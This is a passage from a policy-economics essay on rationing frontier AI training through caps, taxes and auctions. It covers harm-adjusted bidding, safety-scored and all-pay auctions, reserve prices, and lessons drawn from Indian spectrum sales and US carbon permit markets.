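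The analysis so far assumes that every developer's run is equally harmful. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) considers a regulator that knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause it, and that wants the best worst-case outcome. The regulator can use any price schedule, including one that charges more for larger purchases, but its best policy is to cap how much each buyer may have and charge no tax below the cap.

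For example, nine developers each want 2 units of computation and a tenth wants 12. Harm averages $5 million per unit across the ten developers. If all are equally harmful, the 30 units do $150 million of damage. In the worst case, the nine are harmless and the tenth does $50 million of damage per unit, or $600 million in total. A ceiling of 4 units per developer cuts that to $200 million and doesn't affect the nine. A tax of $5 million per unit would charge the nine for harm they don't do, and charge the tenth developer only 10% of the damage it does.

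The ceiling is also best if the regulator knows that the keenest buyers tend to do more harm. If they tend to do less, Kang finds that a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best. Either could be true for AI, because the largest developers train the most capable models but can also afford the best security. Under Kang's approach, a regulator that can't tell which is true should choose the ceiling, which restricts most the developers that would win an auction.

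### What a high bid means

The usual argument for auctioning a limited number of licences is that a licence is worth most to the highest bidder, and its worth to the holder is a fair guide to its worth to society, so an auction gives it to the holder who will use it best.

The claim about the highest bidder is roughly right if bidders can borrow what they need, but a bid can include both the profit from using the licence and what the bidder would lose if someone else won. An established company might bid partly to keep a rival out, for instance. The claim about society is much weaker, and the best-known criticism of it comes from an unusual sale.

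When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them, but both badly wanted to keep them away from other buyers. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, point out that Ukraine did well by not selling them to anyone. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and an extra $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was also thought to have cancelled around $900 million of Ukraine's debt.

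In their model, each buyer cares who else might get the item. This example applies it to a single training licence, with made-up figures in millions of dollars. Developer A has the most profitable plans but weak security, and criminals who stole its AI model would use it to attack B and C.

| Developer | Profit from the licence | Loss to each rival if it wins | Profit minus rivals' losses | Highest worthwhile bid |
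|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 35 | 30 | 105 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 20 | 65 |

B will pay up to $95 million, because winning brings it $60 million and spares it the $35 million it would lose to A's carelessness. A will pay up to $105 million. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, A gets the licence for $95 million. The three developers together then gain $30 million before the payment to the government, compared with $50 million if B had won.

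Fear of A winning raises the other bids, which offers some protection. With only two developers in the auction, A would win only if its profit exceeded B's by more than the difference in the harm they do to each other, and that would be the right result for the two of them. The auction can fail when the harm is spread over several victims, because each bids only on its own behalf. C would be willing to give B $15 million to help it outbid A, and both would be better off, but competition law might forbid the deal, and with many victims each would prefer to let the others pay.

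Most people whom a dangerous model could hurt won't be bidding in the auction. If A's model would also do $50 million of damage to the public, training it would leave society as a whole $20 million worse off, but A would still bid $105 million. Jehiel and colleagues mention that a sale can also harm the seller, which is one way to represent a government that counts harm to the public. The efficient rule is then to subtract from each buyer's profit all the harm that buyer would do to others, sell to the buyer with the highest result, and keep the licence if every result is negative.

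A rival's loss does not always count as harm in this sense. If A took customers from B by offering a better product, the customers would gain much of what B lost. Jehiel and colleagues add up only the gains and losses of the seller and the buyers, so a regulator that copied their rule too literally could protect companies from competition.

A seller that knows all these figures can reach the efficient result and make more money than it would from an ordinary auction. In the example, it would sell to B for $95 million and charge C another $30 million for keeping the licence away from A, for a total of $125 million. If every buyer did more harm than it stood to gain, the seller would do best to sell to nobody and charge them all for withholding the licence. But the scheme works only because the seller threatens that, if anyone refuses to take part, it will sell to the buyer they fear most.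 A safety regulator could hardly threaten to license the least careful developer, and such a threat would not be credible.

In practice the seller doesn't know the figures and can't learn them by asking. Jehiel and colleagues prove that when only the buyer knows how much harm it would do to others, no workable set of rules can make its chance of winning depend on the harm it reports. Because the harm falls on other people, the buyer would report whatever number gave it the best chance. The seller therefore has to use the average harm instead.

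In one worked example, two buyers' profits, and the harm each would do to the other, are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Accounting for the average harm of ½ raises the lowest price a revenue-maximising seller should accept from ½ to ¾. Because this adjustment uses average harm rather than each buyer's own, it errs in both directions. A buyer that would make a profit of 0.7 and do only 0.1 of harm can't win, while one that would make 0.8 and do 0.95 of harm might.

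### Screening and scoring the bidders

A regulator that wants to auction licences therefore needs evidence about harm that doesn't depend on what bidders say. The simplest way to use it is to require developers to pass a safety test before they bid. If A fails, B wins, and the developers' combined gain rises from $30 million to $50 million. The government earns less, because B now has to beat only C, whose highest worthwhile bid drops to $35 million once A is no longer a threat.

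A pass mark gives developers no reason to do better than pass. The regulator could instead score the bids on safety as well as price:

score = bid − assessed harm to others

On the bids in the table, A scores 105 − 70 = 35, B scores 95 − 10 = 85 and C scores 65 − 10 = 55. B wins, and A could beat it only if evaluators put A's harm below $20 million instead of $70 million. Cutting A's assessed harm by $1 million raises its score as much as bidding another $1 million. This rewards A for fixing its security, but it equally rewards A for winning over the evaluators.

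Christoph's risk-weighted permits also penalise risk, by making riskier developers buy more of them. The penalty in a scored auction, however, doesn't shrink when permits are cheap. But a single score requires the regulator to put a dollar figure on possible disasters, and no bid should be high enough to make up for some of them. A sensible design would probably use a pass mark for the worst risks and scores for the rest.

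*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers bid by spending on safety instead of offering money to the government. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance, rejects any model below it and allows the rest onto the market. It then pairs the accepted models at random and gives the developer of the safer one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers don't get their spending back.

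With only a minimum, each developer in the model spends just enough to reach it. With the premium, a developer that values the premium at v spends an extra

v × F(v) − (the area under F between 0 and v)

where F(v) is the share of developers that value the premium at v or less. Suppose these values are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. A developer at the top then spends $5 million more than the minimum, and one that values the premium at $4 million spends $0.8 million more. The average is about $1.7 million. The premiums themselves are worth about $3.3 million per developer to those who win them, or twice the extra safety spending. That looks poor value for a tax credit, but could be a bargain for faster approval, if it costs the regulator little and doesn't make the approval careless.

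Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a minimum alone. These figures come from calculations with assumed distributions of values, so they don't predict what real companies would do. The paper's one experiment with real data tests the assumption that compliance costs money. As the share of minority faces in the training data rose from 5% to 50%, the measured gap in how image classifiers treated racial groups fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. Measuring that gap is very different from measuring whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid.

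The design also doesn't ration anything, since any number of models can pass. A regulator could adapt it by giving four licences to the four safest entrants, but this would work better for licences to release a model than for licences to train one. If the licences were for training, evaluators would have no finished model to test, and losers would spend some of their money protecting models that nobody ever trained.

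### Dearer computing and safety spending

Selling permits makes large-scale computing more expensive, and developers might save money by cutting safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled this choice in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, several developers race to build an advanced system, and each divides the computation it buys between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with 60 units against a rival's 40 wins 60% of the time. The winner gets a fixed prize, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer is harmed.

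Performance and safety depend on computation as follows:

performance = B × (computation for performance)^β

safety = A × (computation for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means a nine in ten chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computation, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1.5, a 1% gain in performance lowers safety by about 1.5% unless the developer spends more on safety.

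When the developers are identical, a higher price for computation makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and more likely if θ is smaller. If developers halve both kinds of computation, safety is multiplied by ½ raised to the power α − θβ. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If θ is 1.5, the cut reduces that chance to about 8.5%, because the less capable system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the cut increases the chance to about 11.7%, because doing less safety work raises the risk more than having a weaker system lowers it.

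People who think that very capable systems will be disproportionately hard to control should therefore expect more expensive computing to help. There is little evidence on the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they got larger, but this may not hold for systems powerful enough to cause a disaster.

They also consider charging developers different prices. A large enough discount for a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, since its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a smaller discount for a somewhat more careful developer can backfire, because its rivals may take less care in order to keep up. The result can be worse than if the less careful developer had received the discount. When safety becomes much harder as performance rises, a modest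 discount usually does less damage if it goes to the more productive developer, because it widens the leader's advantage and reduces the pressure on it. A regulator therefore can't assume that cheaper permits for companies it regards as responsible will make everyone safer.

The model doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, which is an important omission for licensing because a capped auction forces some of them out. The results on large discounts suggest that forcing some out might improve safety while concentrating power in fewer companies. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

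The form of the licence also matters, because the model concerns the price of each unit of computation. A flat price of $50 million for permission to do a run doesn't make any particular unit more expensive, so a developer that has paid it has no new reason to shift computation between performance and safety. Requiring a permit for each 10²⁵ FLOP does raise the price per unit. If the regulator required permits only for computation that improves performance, and exempted safety testing, developers could save on permits without cutting their safety work, but they would also have an incentive to describe as much of their work as possible as safety testing.

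*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by one of the model's creators, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Giving a discount to developers that pass a safety audit is probably much better. Such a discount resembles the scored auction and also needs a competent auditor.

### Officials, lotteries and queues

If every auction needs officials to judge safety, they might as well choose the winners too. Official review is the only method that can directly address the problem in the missile example, since officials can ask how much harm each applicant would do to everyone else. With perfect information, they would give the licence to B. American officials already review exports of some advanced chips to China case by case.

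Official reviews would also be slow. If a regulator can examine six applications a year and receives 18, the last applicant waits three years. If leading runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would by then be 125 times as large as when the company applied, and its plans would be worthless. An auction doesn't remove this delay if every bidder must first pass a full safety review, but officials would not have to rank the applicants that pass. The law professor Shi-Ling Hsu, in *Prices versus quantities*, notes that fees and tradable permits both leave decisions to companies and minimise adjudication. This saves work only when officials have little to judge about each company, which is more true of carbon dioxide than of AI.

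Official review also encourages lobbying. If a licence is worth $50 million, each of three applicants might spend $10 million on lawyers and lobbyists, and the public gets nothing for that $30 million. In an auction, much of what companies spend to win goes to the government, but some of the lobbying shifts to the size of the cap, the rules on who may bid and the safety scores. A fixed fee can also attract lobbying. Weitzman remarks that if an executive agency sets prices while a legislature sets quantities, prices will be more flexible but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests.

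A lottery is quick and nobody can influence the draw, but it awards licences without regard to who would use them well, and it attracts people who only want to resell them. If a licence is worth $50 million and an application costs $1 million, applying is profitable on average until there are about 50 applicants, who together spend as much as the licence is worth. Making applications cheaper just attracts more applicants. A strict safety test would discourage applicants with no real plans, but officials would have to test everyone who remained.

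First come, first served is simple if there are fewer applicants than licences. Otherwise it rewards speed, even though the aim is to make developers more careful. Companies would apply before their plans were ready, or for runs they might never carry out, and those with good contacts in the agency would know first when applications opened. The same problem can arise with a fixed fee. If the government charges $50 million and limits runs to 20, it needs a queue or a lottery if 25 developers are willing to pay.

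| Method | Speed | What companies lobby over | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, no cap | Fast | The fee | Too many runs or too few |
| Auction | Fast, apart from any safety test | The cap, the entry rules and the safety scores | A rich but harmful developer wins |
| Official review | Slow | Every decision | Officials misjudge an applicant |
| Lottery | Fast, apart from any safety test | The entry rules | The winner has little use for the licence |
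| First come, first served | Fast until a queue forms | Opening dates and filing rules | The quickest applicant wins, ready or not |

In the earlier example with three developers, the results depend heavily on the safety test. Without the test, A wins the auction, for a combined gain of $30 million. A lottery does slightly better, averaging about $33 million, because B or C might win. If officials can exclude A, B wins the auction, for a gain of $50 million, while a lottery between B and C averages only $35 million. If A had good security and harmed nobody, the auction would produce $100 million and a lottery about $57 million.

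Kang's paper gives one argument for drawing lots anyway. When sorting applicants wastes a lot of money or effort, and the regulator knows little about how they differ, random choice can give the best worst-case result. This could apply to developers that have all passed the same safety test and whose remaining differences evaluators can't measure. The argument is weaker where an auction is available, because bidding for a licence mostly transfers money to the government rather than wasting it.

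## Setting the reserve price

An auction can end with a price close to zero if a government offers more licences than developers want, or if only a few developers bid. A reserve price prevents this. How high to set it depends on the government's aim, which might be to raise money, to cover the harm the licensed activity does to outsiders, to recover its own costs or to protect itself against bidders who collude. For the single training licence used as an example below, these aims lead to reserve prices ranging from about $3 million to $70 million.

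### The reserve that raises the most money

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out how a seller should set a reserve when it doesn't know what buyers would pay. Suppose a licence is worth between zero and $100 million to each developer, every value is equally likely, and one developer's value reveals nothing about another's. The winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.

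Raising the reserve slightly brings in more money if exactly one developer's value is above it, because that developer then pays the reserve. But it loses the sale if the highest value was only just enough. At the best reserve, r, the expected gain and loss are equal, which gives

r − (1 − F(r)) ÷ f(r) = t

Here F(r) is the chance that a developer's value is r or less, f(r) measures how densely values cluster around r, and t is what the licence is worth to the seller if nobody buys it. In the example, in millions of dollars, F(r) is r/100 and f(r) is 1/100. The left side becomes 2r − 100, so

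r = 50 + t ÷ 2

If the government gains nothing by keeping the licence, t is zero and the best reserve is $50 million. If the licence would do $20 million of harm to the public, keeping it avoids that harm, so t is $20 million and the best reserve rises to $60 million. Myerson doesn't discuss public harm, but it is natural to include it in t.

A government that cares only about efficiency should set its reserve at $20 million, the harm the licence does, so that it sells whenever a developer values the licence at more than that. A $60 million reserve lets the government charge more when a keen buyer appears, but it turns away developers who value the licence at between $20 million and $60 million, even though society would gain from selling to them.

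This table assumes $20 million of harm and gives averages in millions of dollars.

| Reserve | Unsold with two bidders | Unsold with five bidders | Revenue minus harm, two bidders | Winner's value minus harm, two bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | 13.3 | 46.7 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.03% | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| 50 | 25% | 3% | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| 60 | 36% | 8% | 27.7 | 39.5 |

The formula doesn't include the number of bidders. A small change in the reserve brings a gain or a loss only when every other bidder's value is below the reserve, so the chance of that happening affects both equally and cancels out. The number of bidders does affect how much revenue the reserve adds. Leaving harm aside, a $50 million reserve raises average revenue from $33.3 million to $41.7 million with two bidders. With five, it raises it from $66.7 million to only $67.2 million, which is hardly worth the 3% chance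 of selling nothing.

There is a reasonable case for setting the reserve somewhat above the efficient level. Taxes discourage work and investment, so a dollar of auction revenue may be worth more than a dollar to the public if it replaces a dollar of tax. If it is worth $1.30, the best reserve in the example is about $31 million, only about half the reserve that maximises revenue minus harm.

In the United States, setting a reserve to raise revenue could also cause legal trouble. Schwartz notes in *Condensed Version of Marketable Permit Report* that the Supreme Court has warned agencies against fees that discourage an activity or put them "in search of revenue", because only Congress can levy taxes. Schwartz thinks permit auctions are different, since the cap discourages the activity and the auction only decides who gets the permits. That defence is weaker if the reserve is high enough to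 leave permits unsold, because the price then also discourages the activity. An agency without clear authority from Congress would probably be safer with a reserve based on harm.

### Harm, costs and collusion

When a government sells many licences, a reserve based on harm should reflect the harm from the last licence sold, which may differ from the average. In the earlier example of a cap of 20 training runs, the government expected the 20th run to be worth $50 million and cause $50 million of harm, but its estimate of the value was $20 million too high or too low. If it adds a reserve to the cap, developers carry out fewer runs when runs are worth less than expected, which is when the last few cause more harm than they are worth.

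The best reserve to add to that cap depends on how quickly harm grows. If each further run does $1 million more harm than the one before, the best reserve is $46 million, and developers stop at 16 runs when demand is weak. If each further run does $10 million more harm than the one before, the best reserve is about $36 million, because the government has less reason to cut the number of runs below 20. A reserve therefore gives a cap some of the advantages of a fee.

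Setting the reserve to recover costs usually gives the lowest figure. A regulator that spends $18 million a year on reviews and sells six licences would need $3 million from each. But it will have paid for the reviews before the auction, and refusing a $2 million bid won't get the money back. An application fee is a better way to cover those costs. The reserve should include only what the regulator would save by not selling, such as the cost of monitoring the run.

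The best reserve is highest when bidders collude. Suppose five developers agree that only the one with the highest value will bid. Without a reserve, that developer pays nothing. A reserve of $50 million brings in about $48 million on average, and the best reserve, about $70 million, brings in $58 million. If the government sets the $70 million reserve and the developers bid competitively after all, it earns only about 5% less than it could have, but the licence goes unsold 17% of the time.

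A smaller reserve can stop a single large bidder from holding back. In the earlier auction of four permits, any reserve between $30 million and $50 million would have removed developer A's incentive to hold back without changing the price that honest bidding produced.

### An extra bidder can beat the best reserve

Bulow and Klemperer (1996) prove in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* that, on fairly standard assumptions, a seller with no reserve and one extra bidder earns more on average than a seller with the ideal reserve, whatever the original number of bidders. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 million, the ideal reserve for a single bidder is $50 million. The bidder accepts it half the time, so revenue averages $25 million. With two bidders and no reserve, the price is the lower of their two values, which averages $33.3 million. Six bidders with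 no reserve bring in an average of $71.4 million, compared with $67.2 million from five bidders and the ideal reserve.

Their explanation uses marginal revenue, a concept from monopoly theory. In the example, a developer with value v has a marginal revenue of 2v − 100, which is the left side of Myerson's formula. The average revenue from an auction equals the average marginal revenue of the winner. With one bidder, a reserve replaces a negative marginal revenue with zero. Adding a second bidder instead of a reserve gives the seller the higher of the two bidders' marginal revenues. The second bidder's marginal revenue averages zero, so when the first bidder's is negative, the second bidder does at least as well on average as the reserve. When the first bidder's is positive, the second bidder's is sometimes higher.

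The result requires that the licence be worth at least as much to the extra bidder as to the seller. If there is only a 60% chance that the second bidder has any use for the licence, average revenue without a reserve falls to $20 million, and selling to a single bidder with a $50 million reserve raises more on average.

This condition can fail when a licence does harm. If the harm is $20 million, one bidder and the ideal reserve of $60 million earn the government an average of $16 million after subtracting the harm. With two bidders and no reserve, it earns only $13.3 million, because it sometimes sells to a developer with little use for the licence. With two bidders and the efficient reserve of $20 million, it earns $17.1 million, so the extra bidder is again worth more than the ideal reserve. A safety regulator should therefore probably set the reserve at the level of harm and put its remaining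 effort into attracting qualified bidders.

A high reserve can also drive bidders away. Bulow and Klemperer point out that a reserve may reduce the number of bidders if companies have to pay to take part before they know what the item is worth to them. An AI developer might have to prepare an expensive safety case before bidding, and would be less willing to do so if much of the possible profit would go to the government. But if companies decide one after another whether to enter, a reserve can encourage entry, because it makes it harder for an early bidder to scare off the rest with a high bid.

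### Licences nobody bought

India has some of the best-documented cases of reserves set too high. In 2016 it offered mobile operators the 700 MHz band, whose signals travel far and pass easily through walls, at a reserve of 115 billion rupees (about $1.7 billion) per megahertz. According to BloombergQuint's *GSMA Wants Government To Revisit 700 MHz Spectrum Band Pricing* (2016), no one bought the band, and nearly 60% of all the spectrum in that auction went unsold. In *There are lessons to be learnt from India’s 700 MHz auction*, the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, put the reserve for the whole band at $60 billion and called it unrealistic.

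The government cut the reserve by 43% and tried again in 2021, but still sold none of the 700 MHz band (International Institute of Communications, *India raises record revenue as 700 MHz spectrum goes unsold*, 2021). In 2022, six years after the first attempt, the operator Jio bought 10 megahertz across the country for 393 billion rupees (ICICIdirect, *Auction concludes, government nets Rs 1.5 lakh crore*, 2022). Jio paid about 39 billion rupees per megahertz, roughly a third of the original reserve, and nobody bid against it. The rest of the band on offer remained unsold.

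Other bands sold poorly too. In 2021 the government sold only 37% of the spectrum it offered, going by the totals in TRAI (2022), a report from India's telecoms regulator. TRAI's *Recommendations on The Auction of Radio Frequency Spectrum in the Frequency Bands* (2026) shows that operators bought only 141 of the 10,522 megahertz offered in June 2024. Most of the unsold spectrum was in cheap, short-range bands, but even measured by value at the reserve price, only about 12% of the total sold.

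The reserves may not have been the main cause of these failures. TRAI argues that spectrum goes unsold for many reasons, including operators' finances and the spectrum they already hold, and that prices have been falling worldwide as governments release more spectrum. Competition in India had also shrunk. In 2015 bidders pushed the price above the reserve in 50 of the 63 combinations of band and region in which spectrum sold. In 2021 they did so in none of 74. The 700 MHz band is stronger evidence that the reserve was the main problem, because some of it sold after the price came down, but by then operators were also preparing to launch 5G.

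TRAI estimates the value of spectrum with several methods and sets the reserve at a percentage of the average. That percentage was 80% before 2022 and is now 70%. In February 2026 TRAI recommended 60% for most combinations of band and region that had failed to sell in both 2022 and 2024. Several telecoms companies wanted about 50%. TRAI calls the choice "an exercise in judgement rather than arithmetic", which seems right. Its position is a little awkward, though, because it is lowering reserves to encourage demand while denying that they are a very significant cause of unsold spectrum.

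TRAI's method is also somewhat circular. It uses prices from earlier auctions, and in most recent cases those prices were the old reserves. From a sale at the reserve, a regulator learns that one buyer valued the spectrum at least that highly, but not what a second buyer would have paid. If it treats such prices as evidence of market demand, it may base new reserves on its own earlier guesses.

Idle spectrum is mostly waste, because using it would do little harm. An unused licence to train a dangerous model may be no loss. Unsold AI licences would therefore be a sign of failure only if the training runs they allowed would have done more good than harm.

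### Prices that started low

Low reserves do little damage when plenty of bidders compete. In June 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 200 mobile licences that an earlier buyer had returned. The first round drew only $55 million in bids, about 2% of what the same licences drew in the original auction (Forrester, 2026, *FCC opens AWS-3 spectrum auction*). At the end of the first week, 39 licences had no bids. A week later, 190 had more than one bidder (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Demand Picked Up This Week in AWS-3 Re-Auction*). The auction ended after 72 rounds with more than $3.5 billion in bids (Forrester, 2026, *FCC’s AWS-3 auction wraps at $3.5bn*), slightly above the $3.4 billion the earlier buyer had agreed to pay.

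One company had an unusual reason to want high prices, so this was not a clean test. EchoStar, which owns the earlier buyer, would have had to make up the difference if the licences sold for less than $2.9 billion. *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (Neenan, 2026) reports an analyst's suspicion that EchoStar was bidding to push up the total. Soon after the total passed $3 billion, somebody stopped bidding on about 100 licences. If the analyst is right, EchoStar's bids worked rather like a hidden reserve price.

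Without enough competition, a low reserve can let licences sell for far less than bidders would pay. New Zealand sold spectrum in 1990 with no reserve, under a rule that winners paid the second-highest bid, and one company that had bid NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000. In 2000 Switzerland planned to auction four mobile licences to nine bidders, but mergers and joint bids left only four bidders just before the auction. Since there were enough licences for all of them, the price stayed close to a very low reserve. The Swiss government raised about €20 per resident, compared with about €650 in Britain that spring. The Swiss case is more relevant to AI, where a couple of partnerships could remove most of the competition.

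### Floors in carbon auctions

Carbon regulators often set a reserve price, or floor, because they can't be sure that their cap will limit emissions. In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, several north-eastern American states cap emissions from power plants. Emissions fell well below the cap, and from mid-2010 to the end of 2012 permits sold at or within a few cents of the floor, which was just under $2 a ton. In September 2011 the states sold fewer than a fifth of the permits on offer. Prices recovered in 2013 after the states announced a much tighter cap. Europe's carbon market had no floor when its permits became almost worthless in 2007.

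California's floor price for carbon permits started at $10 a tonne in 2012 and rises each year by 5% plus inflation. In May 2016, when the floor was $12.73, California and its partner Quebec sold only about 11% of the current permits they offered. Companies already had plenty, and business groups were suing, arguing that the auctions were an illegal tax. For part of that year, companies could buy permits from one another for slightly less than the floor, because the floor applied only to the government's own sales. A state appeals court rejected the tax claim in April 2017, the legislature extended the programme that July, and the auctions began to sell out again.

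A price floor like this would fix one weakness in Christoph's risk-weighted permits, which reward better safeguards only while permits are expensive enough. In the earlier example, a reserve of a little over $4 million would preserve the reward even if the regulator issued too many permits, as long as developers couldn't buy them much more cheaply from one another.

### A reserve for AI permits

Belfield estimates that five to ten companies are capable of frontier runs, which suggests enough bidders for one licence but perhaps not for several. Suppose the government sells four licences, each developer wants one, and each developer's value is again equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100 million. With a $50 million reserve, at least one licence goes unsold 81% of the time if there are five bidders and 17% of the time if there are ten. A $20 million reserve reduces these figures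 to 26% and less than 0.1%. The low risk of an unsold licence in the single-licence example is therefore a poor guide to the risk when several are sold.

The government would also have to guess the range of values, because developers keep their plans private and nobody has held such an auction before. Suppose it believes that values go up to $100 million and sets a $50 million reserve for a single licence with five bidders. If values go up to only $60 million, the licence goes unsold 40% of the time, and average revenue is about a quarter below what the best reserve would bring. If they go up to $200 million, the shortfall is less than 1%. When several developers are competing, guessing too low is safer, unless the government suspects collusion or the lower reserve would be below the harm.

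Myerson's assumption that bidders' values are unrelated is also doubtful for AI. A new training method, or a fall in what customers will pay for AI services, would change what a licence is worth to every developer. If values fall together, adding bidders does little to protect the government from an unsuitable reserve. Developers also differ greatly in size, and Myerson's full solution sets a higher reserve for those that might value a licence very highly. A developer that would value a licence at $200 million at most would face a reserve of $100 million, while one with a limit of $60 million would face $30 million. This resembles a discount for small bidders, but its purpose is to raise more from large ones.

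### What market prices can show

The rental price of computing can be a misleading guide to the value of a licence, because a developer will pay at most what the run is worth minus the cost of the computing. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is worth $250 million. At $2 per chip-hour the computing costs about $140 million, so the developer would pay up to $110 million for a licence. If a factory problem pushes the price to $3, the computing costs $210 million and the licence is worth only $40 million. A reserve tied to the rental price would rise by half while the value of the licence fell by almost two-thirds.

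But if rental prices rise because AI has become more profitable, the licence may become more valuable too. To tell why prices rose, a regulator would need to look at how much computing was sold. An increase suggests stronger demand, while a decrease suggests a supply problem.

Good price data are also hard to find. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a market in which AI companies phone cloud providers for quotes and almost every deal is different. Advertised hourly rates may therefore be far from what large developers pay. A public exchange would give a regulator better evidence, and Salmon reports that the auction economist Paul Milgrom's company was planning one. Even with an exchange, the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power might be able to influence any index used to set the reserve, and some of them would be bidding for permits.

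Prices from earlier permit auctions would be more useful than any of these, as long as several bidders had pushed them above the reserve. The first auction would have no earlier prices to draw on, so the regulator could ask developers for their costs and contracts, estimate the value of a run in several ways and set the reserve well below the average of those estimates, as TRAI does.

### Keeping the reserve up to date

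A fixed reserve on computation would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate a permit for 10²⁵ FLOP buys 2.8 times as much each year, measured by the computation it would have taken a year earlier. A regulator that wanted to charge the same for the same capability could use this rule:

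new reserve = old reserve × efficiency gain × inflation

Ignoring inflation, a $4 million reserve price would rise to $11 million after one year and $32 million after two. California's 5% annual increase would be far too small.

The rule makes sense only if harm grows in line with what the computation can produce, and it may not. Once anyone can download a model of a certain ability, training another adds less danger, so the harm from a given capability could fall as the technology spreads. A permit of fixed size may also become less valuable to developers, even as it allows them to train more capable models. The computation used in leading runs has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a run as large as today's largest would be a twenty-fifth the size of the largest in two years. An automatic increase could therefore raise the reserve above what any developer would pay for a permit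 to train a model that was no longer very dangerous.

Efficiency is also hard to measure because developers keep many of their methods secret, and outside estimates arrive late with wide margins of error. Evaluators should probably reassess harm at least once a year and use the efficiency estimate only to adjust the reserve between assessments. If the reserve also covers monitoring costs, that part should be based on the regulator's own spending, which has little to do with algorithmic efficiency.

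For spectrum, TRAI (2026) recommends a fresh valuation every three years. Between valuations, if the spectrum sold, the reserve is based on the last auction price, adjusted by a bank lending rate after the first year. If it didn't sell, the reserve stays the same. Three years is too long for AI, because leading training runs are growing so quickly. Quarterly or half-yearly auctions would give the regulator newer prices to work from.

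A rule that lowers the reserve after a failed sale gives bidders a reason to wait. In India, waiting six years cut the price of the 700 MHz band by two-thirds. AI developers are less patient, because a delay of even one year could leave them far behind. But there are only five to ten of them, so several might hold back in one auction to get a lower reserve in the next. The regulator can limit the gain from waiting by announcing that the reserve will never fall below its current estimate of harm, even if permits go unsold.

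## Permits withheld from sale, saved or resold

A reserve price leaves permits unsold when demand is weak. A regulator might also hold some back even when demand is strong. It could sell them later to stop the price from jumping, save them for companies that enter the market in a year or two, give them to universities and safety researchers, or cancel them if AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

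The best reason not to sell every permit at once is probably that a government can easily cancel the ones it still holds. Taking a permit back from a developer that paid $5 million for it could end in court. Schwartz advises governments to describe permits as temporary licences and never as "rights", partly because holders who think they own property will want compensation when a cap tightens.

One reserve can't serve all these purposes. If the regulator sells the whole reserve in March to contain a jump in prices, a university that applies in September gets nothing. Permits set aside for a purpose can also go unused. Connecticut reserved some of its carbon permits to support voluntary purchases of clean energy, but the account went mostly unused and the state is abolishing it, according to the State of Connecticut's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI)*. A regulator would do better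 to keep a separate reserve for each purpose and set a date on which unclaimed permits are either sold or cancelled.

Britain already reserves computing power for public purposes, though it has no cap and no permits. The government guarantees a share of its publicly funded AI computing to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and to the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports the British AI industry. Both get time on machines, which is more useful to a research body than a permit, because a university with a free permit for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still have to pay about $140 million for the computing. Most safety research needs far less computation than that, so a cap on very large runs wouldn't affect it, but a cap on accelerators might.

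### Release rules in carbon markets

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), the carbon market of the north-eastern American states, has one reserve for high prices and another for low prices, and both operate within its auctions. *CO2 Allowance Auctions Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by RGGI, Inc., the nonprofit that runs the auctions, gives an example of each.

In the high-price example, the states offer 100,000 permits and hold another 50,000 in reserve, with a trigger of $13.

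1. The auctioneer ranks the bids and finds a provisional price for the first 100,000 permits, which is $13.50.
2. Because $13.50 is above the trigger, the auctioneer adds permits from the reserve and gives them to the next-highest bidders, until the price drops to $13 or the reserve runs out.
3. After 48,000 extra permits the price reaches $13, and every winner pays that. The other 2,000 stay in reserve for the next auction that year.

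The low-price reserve does the reverse, withdrawing permits when the price falls below a trigger. If the trigger is $6 and the provisional price is $5.05, the auctioneer withdraws 36,000 of the 100,000 permits, starting with those that would have gone to the lowest winning bidders, and the price rises to $6. Unlike an ordinary price floor, the reserve is limited in size, so once the states have withdrawn their maximum for the year, the price can fall as far as the auction's minimum.

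The rules change in 2027. The 2026 figures come from RGGI, Inc.'s *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026) and *CO2 Allowances Sold for $35 in 72nd RGGI Auction* (2026), and the 2027 figures come from New York's environmental and energy agencies, DEC and NYSERDA.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum price | $2.69 | $9 |
| States withhold permits below | $8.41 (up to 8.4 million) | abolished |
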